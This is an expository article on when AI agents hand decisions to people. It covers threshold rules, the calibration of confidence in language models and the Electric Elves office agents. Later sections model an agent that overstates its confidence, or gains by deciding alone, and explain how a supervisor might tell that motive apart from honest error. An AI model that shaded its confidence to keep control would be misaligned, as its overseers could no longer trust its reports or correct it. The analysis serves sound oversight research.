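# Agents that decide when to hand control to a person, and what happens when their confidence cannot be trusted

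## The decision to hand over and the confidence it rests on

In adjustable autonomy, the amount a system decides alone changes with the situation. For a particular decision, the system can either act itself or pass the authority to a person, which is called a handover or transfer of control. *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe, 2002) calls whether and when to transfer control arguably the fundamental research problem of the field. In many designs the agent makes this choice itself, based on an estimate of how likely its own decision is to be right. The founding example is Electric Elves, a team of office agents from 2000, and the best-known theoretical result comes from the off-switch game, a model of when a machine has reason to let a person decide. In all such designs, the agent's estimate may be wrong, and the agent may benefit from misstating it.

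Horvitz's *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* described LookOut, a Microsoft Research program that ran on top of Outlook. When the user opened a message, LookOut estimated from the text how likely the user was to want an appointment. If the probability was low, it did nothing. If it was high, it opened the calendar and filled in the details. In between, it asked the user. A needless question interrupted someone who might be busy, while a wrong guess could cover the user's work with an unwanted window. The right choice depended on how disruptive each mistake was and how good the estimate was.

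### The threshold rule

Suppose that a decision cannot wait, that a wrong one costs L, and that asking a person costs k. Suppose also that the person always answers correctly. If the agent is right with probability p, acting alone costs (1 − p)L on average and asking costs k, so the agent should act alone only when

(1 − p)L < k, or equivalently p > 1 − k/L.

The agent acts alone when its confidence is above the threshold 1 − k/L. *Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) proves that this is the only threshold that minimises expected cost for an agent whose estimates are perfectly accurate. The paper is about language models, where a handover is usually called escalation. The idea is much older, and researchers who study classifiers that may decline to classify call it Chow's rule, after a 1970 paper.

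If, for illustration, L = 100 and k = 10, the threshold is 0.90. If the person is in a meeting and an interruption raises k to 30, the threshold falls to 0.70. If a more serious mistake raises L to 1,000 while k stays at 10, the threshold rises to 0.99. The threshold therefore depends on the situation rather than on the agent. Horvitz made the same observation about LookOut, arguing that the threshold for acting should rise as a user becomes more absorbed in other work, because an unwanted action is then worse. Some of the earlier schemes that Scerri and colleagues list were cruder. One handed over whenever uncertainty was high, which ignores both L and k, and another whenever an error could do serious harm, which ignores how likely the error is.

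The threshold also depends on the assumption that the person is always right. If they would be right only 95% of the time, the expected loss from asking rises from 10 to 15 because of their mistakes, and the threshold drops from 0.90 to 0.85. The rule also treats k as fixed, but a real person may answer late or never.

### When the estimate is wrong

An agent can only estimate p. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021), a survey of classifiers that can decline to predict, warns that Chow's rule is not appropriate when the confidence scores come from data and so are inexact. In practice, confidence scores nearly always come from data.

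With the same losses of L = 100 for an error and k = 10 for a question, an agent that is right 80% of the time but estimates 95% expects to lose 5 by acting, so it acts. It actually loses 20 per case on average, when asking would have lost 10. An agent that is right 97% of the time but estimates 85% expects to lose 15 by acting, so it asks and loses 10, when acting would have lost 3 on average. The waste is 10 in the first case and 7 in the second. However, needless asking can never waste more than k, here 10, while acting when the agent should have asked can waste up to L − k, here 90, if the agent is always wrong. Overconfidence is therefore more dangerous than underconfidence when an error loses much more than a question. Underconfidence is still a fault, because an agent that always asks saves nobody any work.

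Many errors in an agent's confidence do no harm, because an error changes the decision only if it moves the estimate across the threshold. With a threshold of 0.90, an agent that is right 80% of the time but believes it is right 60% of the time still correctly asks. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) notes that under Chow's rule with a rejection cost of 0.2, it is enough to know that a label's probability is above 0.8, and whether it is above 0.88 or 0.96 makes no difference. Over many varied cases, though, a steady bias moves many estimates across the threshold. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju show that expected cost rises with the size of such a bias in either direction. At the same threshold, an agent that adds 0.10 to every estimate will in effect act on every case above 0.80, and so will fail to hand over the cases between 0.80 and 0.90.

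### Calibration and discrimination

An agent's confidence can be judged separately on calibration and discrimination. Confidence is calibrated when it matches the actual success rate, so that the agent succeeds on 80% of the cases to which it gives 80% confidence. Discrimination is the degree to which confidence is higher on cases the agent gets right than on cases it gets wrong. Researchers usually measure discrimination by the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer received higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 means that every right answer received higher confidence than every wrong one.

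*Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling* (2026) uses pairs of imaginary predictions to show that an agent can have either property without the other. We can use the threshold rule to measure how much the difference matters. The table compares four invented agents, each right on 80% of cases, with L = 100 and k = 10.

| Confidence the agent gives | Calibrated? | Discrimination | What it does | Average cost per case |
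|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% on every case | Yes | None | Always asks | 10 |
| 95% on one half, 65% on the other | Yes | Partial | Acts on one half, asks on the other | 7.5 |
| 100% on the cases it gets right, 0% on the rest | Yes | Perfect | Asks on one fifth | 2 |
| 99% on the cases it gets right, 95% on the rest | No | Perfect | Always acts | 20 |

The agent that gives every case 80% confidence is calibrated, but its confidence is useless for deciding which cases to hand over. An agent that could identify exactly which fifth of the cases it would get wrong would have a loss of 2 instead of 10, entirely because of better discrimination. Yet the agent that ranks its cases perfectly and gives them all at least 95% has the worst result in the table, because a threshold compares each confidence with a fixed value and ignores their order.

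Poor calibration is the easier fault to repair. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, 2026) uses temperature scaling, a standard method that adjusts a model's raw scores by a single number, fitted here on a separate set of 1,000 questions. This brings confidence closer to actual accuracy but leaves the ranking, and so the AUROC, unchanged. Anyone with a record of past outcomes can make this kind of correction from outside the agent. But if an agent gives every case the same confidence, correcting that number won't help it decide which cases to hand over.

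A good calibration score can therefore mislead. In *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026) compared confidence signals from small language models (0.5 to 7 billion parameters) on 842 test questions, of which the models answered about 28% correctly. The models' stated confidence, converted from words to probabilities, had an average calibration error of 0.037. Agreement among ten sampled answers to the same question did worse, at 0.070, but had twice the resolution, a measure of how well a signal separates questions with different success rates. Stated confidence scored well on calibration because it stayed close to the overall success rate. In nine of the ten combinations of model and task it never rose above 0.50, so a threshold of 0.90 would have made those models ask a person every time. Researchers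 in clinical risk prediction, by contrast, check discrimination far more often than calibration, according to the article *Calibration*, although a model can rank patients well and still overestimate the risk for all of them.

### Three things called confidence

"Confidence" can mean a quantity computed inside the agent, a statement it makes to a person (such as "I am 85% sure"), or the certainty implied by its choice to act or ask. In LookOut, the internal quantity was a text classifier's output. In a language model, it may be the probability the model assigns to its chosen answer, or a value researchers read from its internal activations.

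Of the three, the choice gives the least information about the agent's confidence. If an agent follows the rule with L = 100 and k = 10 and acts alone, an observer who knows its threshold learns only that its estimate was above 0.90. An agent that acts may be sure of its answer, or it may be unsure but give errors little weight. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju separate confidence from the weight given to errors by telling the agent how accurate its prediction is likely to be and finding the accuracy at which it asks half the time.

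Experiments suggest that a language model's stated confidence is a poor substitute for its internal confidence. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (2026) compared the two in 30 models and found that, on average, they were only weakly associated from case to case. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, Kumaran (2026) had models answer a question and rate their confidence, and only later asked them whether to show the answer to a user or abstain. In four models without extended reasoning, the internal probability distinguished right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.62 to 0.80, compared with 0.53 to 0.65 for ratings on a ten-step verbal scale. The ratings predicted the later choice better than they predicted correctness, by a median AUROC difference of 0.13, compared with 0.02 for the internal probability. A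 stated "90%" may therefore reflect the model's readiness to stand by its answer more than its estimate that the answer is correct, in which case a person who reads it as the p of the threshold rule would be misled.

The internal confidence signal does seem to drive the choice to abstain. When Kumaran and colleagues shifted the activations of one model, Gemma 3 27B, along a direction associated with high confidence, the model abstained less, and the reverse shift made it abstain more. They describe two stages, in which the model forms its confidence and then compares it with a threshold, and an agent can fail at either stage.

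Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, found that models failed to compare their confidence with the threshold for answering. They offered models one point for a right answer, nothing for abstaining and a penalty of λ points for a wrong answer, so a model should answer only when its confidence exceeds λ/(1 + λ). That threshold is 0.50 for a penalty of 1 and 0.99 for a penalty of 99. Across penalties from 0.1 to 100, the models barely changed how often they abstained. On HLE, a set of very hard questions, with penalties of 10 or more, GPT-5-mini stated an average confidence of 0.67, well below the 0.91 that a penalty of 10 requires. Its choices agreed with its stated confidence only 26% of the time. When the researchers made the choices for it by applying the threshold to its stated confidence, its average score, scaled by the penalty, rose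 from −0.54 to −0.09. Abstaining on every question would have scored 0, so its stated confidence must also have been too high. The result covers only models from 2025 and penalties described in a prompt. When Kumaran and colleagues gave models an explicit confidence threshold, the models did adjust how often they abstained. Working out a threshold from penalties may be harder for a model than applying one it has been given.

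### Miscalibration and shading

Miscalibration is a mismatch between confidence and actual success that comes from error, not from motive. For example, *Verification of The Weather Channel Probability of Precipitation Forecasts* (Bickel and Kim, 2008) checked rain forecasts for 42 American locations over 14 months. When the channel gave a 20% chance of rain for the same day, rain fell 5.5% of the time. Bickel and Kim suggest this happened because forecasters set the percentage only indirectly, by changing the verbal description, say from "partly cloudy" to "isolated thunder", after which software adjusted the number.

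Shading is reporting a confidence different from one's own estimate because the report affects what one gains. For example, a builder is shading if he privately thinks he has even odds of finishing by Friday but tells the client he is nearly certain to get the job done by then, because he wants to be hired.

Miscalibration can affect all three kinds of confidence. A mistaken internal estimate carries over into both the statement and the choice, and the statement can also be wrong because the agent puts a sound estimate badly into words. Shading is a departure from the internal estimate, so it leaves that estimate unchanged. It distorts the statement, and it can also distort the choice when other people treat the choice as a sign of confidence. For example, an agent that gains by looking capable may act alone even when its internal estimate is below the threshold. If training that rewarded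 high reports eventually raised the internal estimate too, that would be miscalibration, because the agent would be mistaken about itself.

An agent that says it is 95% confident but is right 80% of the time may be mistaken or may be exaggerating on purpose, and a person who sees only reports and outcomes cannot tell which. In *The Confidence Game*, Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti (2026) tell the agent its true chance of success, so any gap between that and its report comes from incentives. If reports run 15 points too high because of a steady error, a supervisor can correct them by subtracting 15. But an agent that gains from high reports has reason to respond to that correction by reporting even higher.

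Any scheme of this kind raises three questions: who sets the threshold, where the confidence comes from, and who can check it. In LookOut, the designers supplied default values for the costs, and users could replace them or set the thresholds directly. The confidence came from a classifier initially trained on about 1,000 messages, half of them relevant to scheduling, and nothing rewarded the program for a high figure. Users could check it easily because they knew at once whether they wanted the calendar. LookOut also recorded the messages after which users opened the calendar themselves, which provided evidence of when it had wrongly failed to act. When many other agents ask a person to decide, the person's decision replaces the agent's and nobody learns whether the agent would have been right, so its underconfidence can go unnoticed even though its overconfidence shows up as errors.

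## Electric Elves: office agents that chose when to ask

Electric Elves was a team of software agents that handled everyday arrangements for a research group at the University of Southern California's Information Sciences Institute. Each user had a personal agent named Friday after Robinson Crusoe's servant. Friday rescheduled meetings when its user was running late, volunteered the user for talks, ordered lunch and posted the user's location on a web page. It contacted the user through a dialog box on the office workstation, a mobile phone or a Palm VII handheld computer, which could carry a GPS receiver. Ten people used the system heavily between June and December 2000, and the agents ran day and night.

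The project began as a study of how agents coordinate with one another. In *Electric Elves*, their account of what went wrong, Tambe, Bowring and colleagues (2008) list adjustable autonomy among the problems they had not expected. It arose because Friday's decisions depended on things only its user knew. A GPS reading might place the user across town ten minutes before a meeting without showing whether she still meant to come. She could answer in seconds, but an agent that kept asking would use up the time it was supposed to save.

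Friday faced four decisions of this kind: whether the user would attend a meeting on time, whether the user was willing to take on an open role such as giving a talk, when to close the auction that filled such a role, and whether to order lunch and what to order. The decision about attendance came up most often and was the hardest, so Scerri and colleagues focus on it. Both asking and acting could harm people other than the user. The other attendees sat waiting in the meeting room while a question went unanswered, and they lost the meeting if Friday wrongly cancelled it.

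### Two decision trees and a time-out

The first version followed an earlier meeting-scheduling assistant, CAP, and used C4.5, an algorithm that builds a decision tree (a series of tests on a case's features that ends in a recommendation) from recorded examples. Each Friday agent learned two trees. An action tree predicted what the user would want done, such as delaying the meeting by five minutes. A permission tree predicted whether the user would let Friday do it without asking. During training, Friday suggested an action in a dialog box, and the user could choose a different one and tick a box to say whether Friday should ask in similar situations.

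In *DON'T CANCEL MY BARCELONA TRIP*, Scerri, Tambe and colleagues (2000) describe a two-week trial of a prototype with five users. The action tree used eleven attributes of each case and the permission tree twelve, including the user's location and seniority and the number of people attending. They report on two of the more experienced users. For one of them, Friday stopped making mistakes after ten meetings, and he gave it full autonomy. The other tended to choose a different remedy each time, so his Friday kept making mistakes, and he gave it no autonomy. Both users seem to have judged their agents sensibly, though on only 20 and 10 cases.

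However, neither tree contained anything like the threshold rule. The permission tree learned when a user was content to let Friday act, but it did not estimate how likely the action tree was to be right or how much harm a mistake would do.

A different problem appeared first. When the permission tree said to ask, Friday asked and then waited for as long as it took. If the user never answered, the other participants went to the meeting and wasted their time. The researchers therefore added a time-out: after five minutes without an answer, Friday did whatever the action tree recommended. Performance improved, but when the group began to run the system around the clock, Scerri and colleagues recorded four dramatic failures:

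- Tambe's Friday wrongly cancelled a meeting with the division director, because it had over-generalised from its training examples.
- Pynadath's Friday wrongly cancelled the group's weekly research meeting when the time-out forced it to choose.
- One Friday delayed the same meeting almost 50 times, by five minutes each time. It was applying a learned rule correctly but took no account of the nuisance to everyone else.
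- Tambe's Friday volunteered him for a presentation he did not want to give. It had over-generalised from a few examples, and it acted when the time-out expired.

The time-out gave the decision back to Friday in the cases that the user had wanted to decide. The action tree was no better at those cases after five minutes without a reply, and the design did not check whether its recommendation was good enough to act on, or whether cancelling a meeting was riskier than postponing it. The 50 delays had a separate cause. Friday considered only the current decision, and each delay was reasonable by itself, so it could not recognize that one long delay would have been better. Scerri and colleagues thought that C4.5 might in theory have learned to handle all this, but only from a very large amount of training data.

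### Planning what to do if nobody answers

The replacement used transfer-of-control strategies, which are sequences of handovers and delays that the agent follows until whoever has control makes the decision. Scerri and colleagues write *A* when the agent decides, *e* when another party (here the user) has control, and *D* when the agent changes the arrangements to gain time, for example by postponing the meeting. In the strategy *eA*, Friday asks the user, waits, then decides alone. In *eDeA*, it asks, postpones the meeting if no answer comes, gives the user more time to reply, and only then decides alone. The first version had used plain *e* until it was given a time-out, and then *eA* with a fixed wait of five minutes.

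To compare strategies, the agent needs four inputs:

- the decision quality of each party, meaning the expected value of the decision that party would make, counting the cost of its errors;
- the probability that the user will answer at each moment;
- the wait cost, which builds up while the decision remains unmade and stops rising at some deadline;
- the cost of a delay action and the amount of time it gains.

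Write Q(t) for the decision quality of whoever has control at time t, P(t) for the probability density of an answer at that time, and W(t) for the wait cost up to then. The expected utility of a strategy is

EU = ∫₀^∞ P(t) [Q(t) − W(t)] dt.

In words, the agent takes each moment at which the decision might come, works out how good the decision would be minus what the waiting would have cost, and averages over those moments. For *eA*, let U be the user's decision quality and F be Friday's. If Friday takes control back at time T, and S(T) is the probability that the user has not answered by then, the formula becomes

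EU(eA) = ∫₀ᵀ P(t) [U(t) − W(t)] dt + S(T) [F(T) − W(T)].

A delay changes the wait cost. Suppose that at time s Friday postpones the meeting by v minutes, and that this costs c. If the user then answers at time t, the result is worth

U(t) − W(s) + W(s − v) − W(t − v) − c.

The team has already lost W(s). From then on, the cost grows as it would have grown v minutes earlier, when it was rising more slowly. Suppose the wait cost is 10 when the meeting should start and doubles every five minutes. If the user answers ten minutes late, the wait has cost 40. If Friday had postponed the meeting by 15 minutes at the start, at a cost of 8, the total would have been about 22: the 10 already lost, just under 4 for the next ten minutes, and the 8 for the delay. But if the user answers after one minute, the postponement raises the total from about 12 to about 18. In Scerri and colleagues' model, too,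 a delay is worth most when the user is neither very likely nor very unlikely to answer, because the extra time is wasted if the user never answers and unnecessary if the user answers at once.

This model reduces to the threshold rule when the user answers immediately and is always right. There is then no loss from waiting, and the user's decision is worth (1 − p)L more than Friday's.

Scerri and colleagues also compare their model with Horvitz's 1999 work on LookOut. They count both acting and deliberately doing nothing as *A*, since the agent decides alone in either case. When waiting does no harm, their model gives the same choices as Horvitz's. But LookOut did not allow for a user who answers late or never. When Scerri and colleagues kept the agent's confidence fixed and increased how quickly the harm from waiting grew, the best option changed, so an agent that decides whether to ask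 based only on its confidence would miss the change.

### When to take control back

A time-out is not always a good idea. Lemma 1 of the article gives the condition under which a strategy that ends with the user in control gets better if the agent eventually takes control back. There must be some time t before the deadline d at which

∫ₜᵈ P(t′) W(t′) dt′ − W(t) > U(t) − F(t).

The left side is the expected cost of waiting further, and the right side is what the team gains if the user decides instead of Friday. This reading of the left side requires P to be the probability of an answer given that none has come by time t. The case for taking control back is therefore stronger if costs build up faster, the user becomes less likely to answer, or Friday's decisions are nearly as good as the user's.

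The lemma also implies that if the wait cost rises at a steady rate and the user is always equally likely to answer in the next minute, an agent that was right to ask should keep waiting, however long it has already waited. Its situation after an hour of silence is the same as it was at the start. Taking control back makes sense only if the wait cost starts to rise faster or the user becomes less likely to answer. In a meeting, the wait cost does rise faster, because people become more annoyed the longer they sit in the room.

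The best moment to take control is the T that maximizes *eA*. In the imaginary meeting above, if the user's decision is worth 30 more than Friday's, Friday should keep waiting as long as 30 times the probability of an answer in the next minute is more than that minute adds to the wait cost. Scerri and colleagues put the average response time at five minutes for a user at a workstation and an hour for one contacted by Palm. Friday should therefore wait until roughly ten minutes after the meeting was due to start if the user is at her workstation, but decide alone seven or eight minutes before the start if she is on a Palm. A fixed five-minute time-out ignores both this difference and the importance of the decision. Scerri and colleagues note that it works well when Friday's decisions are about as good as the user's but very badly when the user's are ten times better. That would explain why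 the first version failed so badly on important meetings.

The article proves that no single strategy is best in every situation, and that for any number of delays, there are situations in which exactly that number is best. Friday therefore needed a way to choose a strategy for each situation and change it when the user moved.

### The decision process inside Friday

Scerri and colleagues used a Markov decision process, a standard model for planning under uncertainty. It consists of states, the actions available in each state, the probability that each action will lead to each next state, and a reward for each step. The probabilities depend only on the current state and action, so the state must include everything relevant about the past. Value iteration, an algorithm, repeatedly updates the value of each state from the values of the states that can follow it. The result is a policy that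 gives, for each state, the action with the highest expected total reward.

For each meeting, Friday's process had 2,800 states, mostly because the designers divided time very finely. A state recorded such things as the time relative to the meeting, the original start time, the user's location and any answer from the user. Friday could ask, wait, delay the meeting by various amounts, cancel it, or announce that the user would or would not attend. The reward function had several parts:

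- a reward for getting a decision from the user;
- a penalty for moving the meeting from its original time, depending on such things as the number of people attending and the length of the delay, and infinite from the fourth delay onwards;
- a penalty for making others wait, based on how late the user would probably be;
- a reward if the meeting took place, and a further reward if the user attended;
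- a cost for contacting the user, which was higher for a phone message than for a dialog box.

*Electric Elves* (Chalupsky, Gil and colleagues, 2002) describes one policy that such a process produced. If the user has not arrived five minutes before the meeting, Friday asks what to do. If the user is still absent at the start time, Friday waits. Five minutes later, it postpones the meeting by 15 minutes without permission. Friday can thus take back control to make a small change, whereas the old time-out could lead straight to a cancellation.

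Friday estimates the quality of its own decisions from the probabilities of different outcomes, and nothing in the design corresponds to a single stated confidence. To evaluate a 15-minute delay, for example, it weighs the probability that the user will arrive 15 minutes late against the probability that she will arrive on time and find that the meeting has moved. It derives those probabilities from her location and a model of her behaviour.

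### What happened in use

Scerri and colleagues calculated the expected utility of several simple strategies and compared them with what the decision process chose. These are the results for a small meeting in which the user was an active participant and did not change location:

| User's location | Decide alone (A) | Ask and wait indefinitely (e) | Ask, then decide alone (eA) | Ask, delay, then decide alone (eDA) | Chosen by the process |
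|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office | 14.8 | −277 | 41.9 | 42.05 | DDeDA |
| Away from the department | 14.8 | −60,000,000 | 31.4 | 28.0 | DDeA |
| Meeting location | 14.8 | −200,000 | 39.2 | 39.1 | eA |

If we ignore initial delays, which the simple model does not capture, the process chose the highest-value strategy in each row. Its advantage over the next best was sometimes tiny, as in the office, where an extra delay added only 0.15. Asking first was worth two to three times as much as deciding alone, but asking without ever taking control back had large negative values. The size of those values comes from the assumption that wait costs grow exponentially, so they are not estimates of real harm. All the values in the table come from parameters that the designers chose, so they are evidence that the process followed the model, but not that the model was right about the office.

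The agents monitored nearly 700 meetings over the seven months, fewer than 20 for some users and more than 250 for others. For most users, about half of the meetings were delayed or cancelled, and Friday usually made at least half of those delays without asking. Chalupsky and colleagues, however, report 1,128 meetings monitored and 285 rescheduled, 230 by Friday and 55 by people. The two articles may have counted meetings differently.

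Each user's Friday could also bid for the user in auctions for presenters, stating whether the user was able and willing to speak. Of the seven auctions Scerri and colleagues list, the agents decided five, including one after only four of the nine users had bid. People decided the other two because of unusual circumstances, such as a visitor. Since the costs and the pattern of bids varied little between auctions, the model predicted that one fixed strategy would be enough. The researchers replaced the decision process with three lines of code that carried out *eA*, and tested them on the logs of three auctions. The original process had closed these auctions with 25%, 14% and 29% of the available time left. The new code would have closed them with 26%, 20% and 23% left.

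The researchers varied the weights in the reward function and counted the states in which Friday's policy was to ask the user. As the penalty for moving a meeting increased, the number of these states rose and then fell, a result that was new to the field. When the penalty was small, Friday could act alone because mistakes did little harm. When it was large, Friday could confidently leave the meeting where it was. In between, the right choice was often unclear, and the user's opinion was most useful. The number also rose and then fell as the penalty for making colleagues wait increased, but for a different reason. When that penalty was large, Friday acted alone despite making poor decisions, because it could not risk a slow answer. An agent may therefore act without asking simply because it expects the person to answer too late.

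To test whether strategies mattered outside the office, the researchers generated random groups of 3 to 25 possible decision-makers. In 70% of cases, the best strategy handed over control more than once. When the harm from waiting grew very slowly, the best strategy was usually to give control to the best decision-maker and leave it there, but when it grew fast, it was usually better to give that decision-maker control briefly and then take it back. Scerri, Sycara and Tambe later used the same kind of strategy to let a few people make key decisions for many uncrewed aircraft (*Adjustable Autonomy in the Context of Coordination*, 2004).

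### How strong the evidence is

Scerri and colleagues consider it the strongest evidence for their approach that none of the four failures happened again after the decision process replaced the trees. They explain that Friday asked before cancelling because a wrong cancellation would be very harmful, that one long delay had a higher expected utility than many short ones, and that Friday could postpone a meeting to gain time when its own decision would be poor. The remaining mistakes were typically minor, such as handing over a few minutes earlier than necessary.

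This is encouraging, but the absence of repeated delays is weak evidence for the planning method. The infinite penalty from the fourth delay onwards made 50 delays impossible regardless of how well Friday planned, and the first version could have had a similar limit. The absence of the other three failures is better evidence, because the new design still allowed Friday to cancel meetings and volunteer its user.

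USC Viterbi's *The Hardest Working Elves in Cyberspace* (2001) describes Tambe's nine-person research group as using themselves as "guinea pigs" for the system. There was no control group, and no one ran the old and new versions side by side, so the comparison is between an earlier and a later period in an office where the developers were also fixing bugs. Some users preferred to arrive a minute or two early in case Friday decided they were late and postponed the meeting, and this habit would have made Friday's task easier. The group noticed that they now sent very few emails about delays, and everyday use by ten people for months is more than most research prototypes achieve. But Scerri and colleagues report only how many delays Friday made alone, not how many of those the user would have wanted. Without that figure, we cannot tell whether Friday's estimate of its own decision quality was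 accurate.

Scerri and colleagues claim that Friday will choose the best strategy if its designer has correct models of how well each party decides and how likely each is to respond. This is a large assumption, because the designers estimated these values, and an error in the estimate of Friday's decision quality would change both when it asks and how long it waits. The researchers partly acknowledged the difficulty by letting users, who might know better, forbid or require particular actions.

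They also assume that a user who answers is right. If the user says to delay the meeting by 15 minutes, the process treats her arrival by the new start time as certain. This assumption is more reasonable here than in most settings because the question is about the user's own plans, but people who are running late often misjudge how late they will be.

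## The Electric Elves model when the agent misjudges itself

Scerri and colleagues used equations to compare strategies, but they did not work out what happens when the agent rates its own decisions too high or too low. The calculations below use the same equations to illustrate that case. The numbers are invented, and the results are not published findings.

### The best moment to take control back

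In the strategy *eA*, the agent asks the user, waits, and decides alone at time T if no answer has come. Let U be the user's decision quality and A the agent's (F in the formula for Friday), both constant over time. Let r be the response rate, so that a user who has not yet answered will do so in the next short interval dt with probability r dt. The average response time is then 1/r.

Suppose the user is still silent at time T. If the agent waits for another dt, there is a probability r dt that the team will get a decision worth U instead of one worth A, so waiting gains r(U − A)dt on average. It also adds W′(T)dt to the wait cost, where W′(T) is the rate at which that cost is rising. The agent should wait as long as the gain is larger than the added cost. If the wait cost rises faster and faster, the best moment to take control back is when the two are equal:

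W′(T) = r(U − A).

Differentiating the expected utility gives the same answer. The probability that the user has not answered by time T is e^(−rT), and

dEU/dT = e^(−rT) [r(U − A) − W′(T)],

which is zero when the two terms in the brackets are equal.

For example, suppose U = 100, A = 40, the user takes five minutes to answer on average (r = 0.2), and W(t) = t², with t in minutes. Then W′(T) = 2T, so 2T = 0.2 × 60 = 12, and the agent should wait six minutes. The user has a 70% chance of answering by then, and the expected utility is about 65.1. Deciding alone immediately would give 40, and asking without ever taking control back would give 50.

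Suppose the agent overstates its decision quality by b. It chooses the T for which W′(T) = r(U − A − b), so it gives the user less time. If it understates its quality, b is negative and it gives the user more time. In every row of the table, the agent's decisions are actually worth 40.

| Error b | Quality the agent believes it has | Wait before it decides alone | Chance of an answer in time | Expected utility |
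|---|---|---|---|---|
| +60 | 100 | 0 minutes (never asks) | 0% | 40.0 |
| +30 | 70 | 3 minutes | 45% | 61.0 |
| 0 | 40 | 6 minutes | 70% | 65.1 |
| −30 | 10 | 9 minutes | 83% | 63.2 |
| −40 | 0 | 10 minutes | 86% | 62.2 |
| −60 | −20 | 12 minutes | 91% | 60.0 |

Small errors do little harm because expected utility changes slowly near its maximum. An agent that overstates its quality by 10 waits five minutes instead of six and loses only 0.3. The loss grows to 4.1 for an overstatement of 30 and 25.1 for one of 60. At 60, the agent rates its decisions as highly as the user's, so it has no reason to ask.

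Understating by the same amounts loses only 1.8 and 5.1. The difference comes from the factor e^(−rT). Waiting too long does harm only if the user is still silent, which becomes less likely with every minute. Taking control back too early removes minutes in which the user was quite likely to answer and waiting still did little harm.

However, this asymmetry depends on the values assumed. If the agent's decisions are worth 90 instead of 40, it should wait only one minute, for an expected utility of 90.9. If it overstates this value by 30, it never asks and loses 0.9. If it understates the value by 30, it waits four minutes and loses 5.0. Overconfidence does less harm here because the user's decision would be only slightly better than the agent's.

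The harm from misjudgment also depends on how quickly the user answers. Suppose the agent's decisions are worth 40 again, but the user takes an hour to answer on average. The agent should then wait only half a minute, for an expected utility of 40.2, and overconfidence can reduce that by no more than about 0.2. But an agent that underrated itself so much that it never took control back would have an expected utility of −7,100, because in this example the wait cost keeps rising until somebody decides. Underconfidence can therefore do much more harm here than under the threshold rule, where needless asking could never waste more than the fixed cost of a question.

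The calculation also leaves out a drawback of asking too often. Scerri and colleagues point out that a user who is handed many decisions is less likely to answer any one of them promptly. An underconfident agent can therefore lower r for the questions it does need help with.

The best T depends only on the difference between U and A, so an agent that overrates the user by 30 waits as long as one that underrates itself by 30. Overrating the user is a realistic error. Schurr, Marecki and Tambe (2008) report in *RIAACT* that human advice sometimes made a team of agents perform worse in simulated disaster responses. An agent that assumes the user decides well may wait too long even if it judges itself perfectly.

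### An agent that values keeping control

Another agent might know that its decisions are worth 40 but gain an extra 30 whenever it makes the decision itself, perhaps because someone rates it on how many decisions it makes without help. If it takes control back at time T, it gets A + 30 − W(T), which is what an agent that overrates itself by 30 expects to get. Both agents therefore take control back after three minutes.

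When the extra value and the error both equal b, the two agents behave identically for any user, response rate and wait cost, so even thousands of recorded handovers could not tell someone which agent is which. The threshold rule has the same problem. If the penalty is 100 for an error and 10 for a question, an agent that gains 10 by acting alone and an agent that adds 0.10 to every confidence estimate will both act whenever their original estimate is above 0.80.

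An observer who knows r and the wait cost can still learn something from the handovers. A wait of three minutes implies that the agent is acting as if U − A were 2 × 3/0.2 = 30. If the true difference is 60, the agent's bias is 30, but the observer cannot tell from the wait how much of that bias is error and how much is motive.

Varying the true difference in quality can rule out some other explanations for the three-minute wait. An agent that wrongly believes the user takes ten minutes to answer on average will also wait three minutes. But if the true difference doubles to 120, this agent will wait six minutes, while one that overrates itself by 30 will wait nine.

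The equivalence also limits how much harm a given bias can do. An agent that places an extra value b on deciding alone chooses the T that maximizes the team's expected utility plus b times the chance that it will decide alone. Compared with the correct T, this choice lowers the team's expected utility by at most b times the increase in that chance, because otherwise the agent would have chosen the correct T. With b = 30, the chance of deciding alone rises from 30% to 55%, so the loss can be at most about 7.4, and the actual loss is 4.1. The same limit applies to an agent that overrates itself by 30, since it makes the same choice.

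To separate error from motive, someone has to change what the agent gains while keeping the task the same. Suppose the agent learns that, for some meetings, nobody will count the decisions it makes alone. At those meetings, it will now wait six minutes if its bias was all motive, still three if its bias was all error, and five if 10 of the 30 was error.

The test must remove the suspected gain rather than offset it. If the supervisor instead penalised the agent 30 for each decision it made alone, both agents would wait six minutes, assuming both cared about the penalty, but this would not show what had caused their earlier behaviour. The test also fails if the agent gains from control in a way the supervisor has not thought of. Alternatively, the supervisor could tell the agent how good its decisions really are, which would remove the error and leave the motive.

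Economists have found the same problem in people. *Belief Elicitation When More Than Money Matters* (Benoît, Dubra and Romagnoli, 2020) studies a common way of measuring how confident people are about their own performance. A participant reports the probability p that they did well on a task, say by placing in the top half, and the experimenter draws a random number x between 0 and 1. If x is no higher than p, the participant wins a prize only if they did well. If x is higher than p, they win the prize with probability x. Someone who cares only about the prize should report their true belief. But someone who enjoys betting on themselves can report a higher p to make the prize more likely to depend on their performance.

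Benoît and colleagues compared this method with one in which participants in effect chose between betting on themselves on one task or on another. Both choices offered the pleasure of betting on oneself, so that pleasure could not favour either. They concluded that, under the usual method, people reported beliefs 18% higher than their true ones for the sake of control, and that at least 68% of what would normally look like overconfidence came from motives other than money. Under the new method, participants gave themselves an average chance of 54% of being in the top half, when an accurate group would average 50%. The usual method had therefore combined a small error in people's beliefs with a larger effect of their motives.

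They also discuss an experiment by Owens, Grossman and Fackler that was closer to a handover, because people chose between betting on their own answer and betting on someone else's. Based on the beliefs they stated, participants would have bet on their own answer 56% of the time if they cared only about money, but they did so 65% of the time. However, a liking for control could also have distorted the experimenters' measure of those beliefs.

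### Why Friday could not shade

Friday had no incentive to misstate its confidence, because the reward function its designers wrote gave it no reward for deciding alone. It also had no way to misstate it, because it didn't report its confidence to anyone. Its bids in auctions described its user, not its own confidence.

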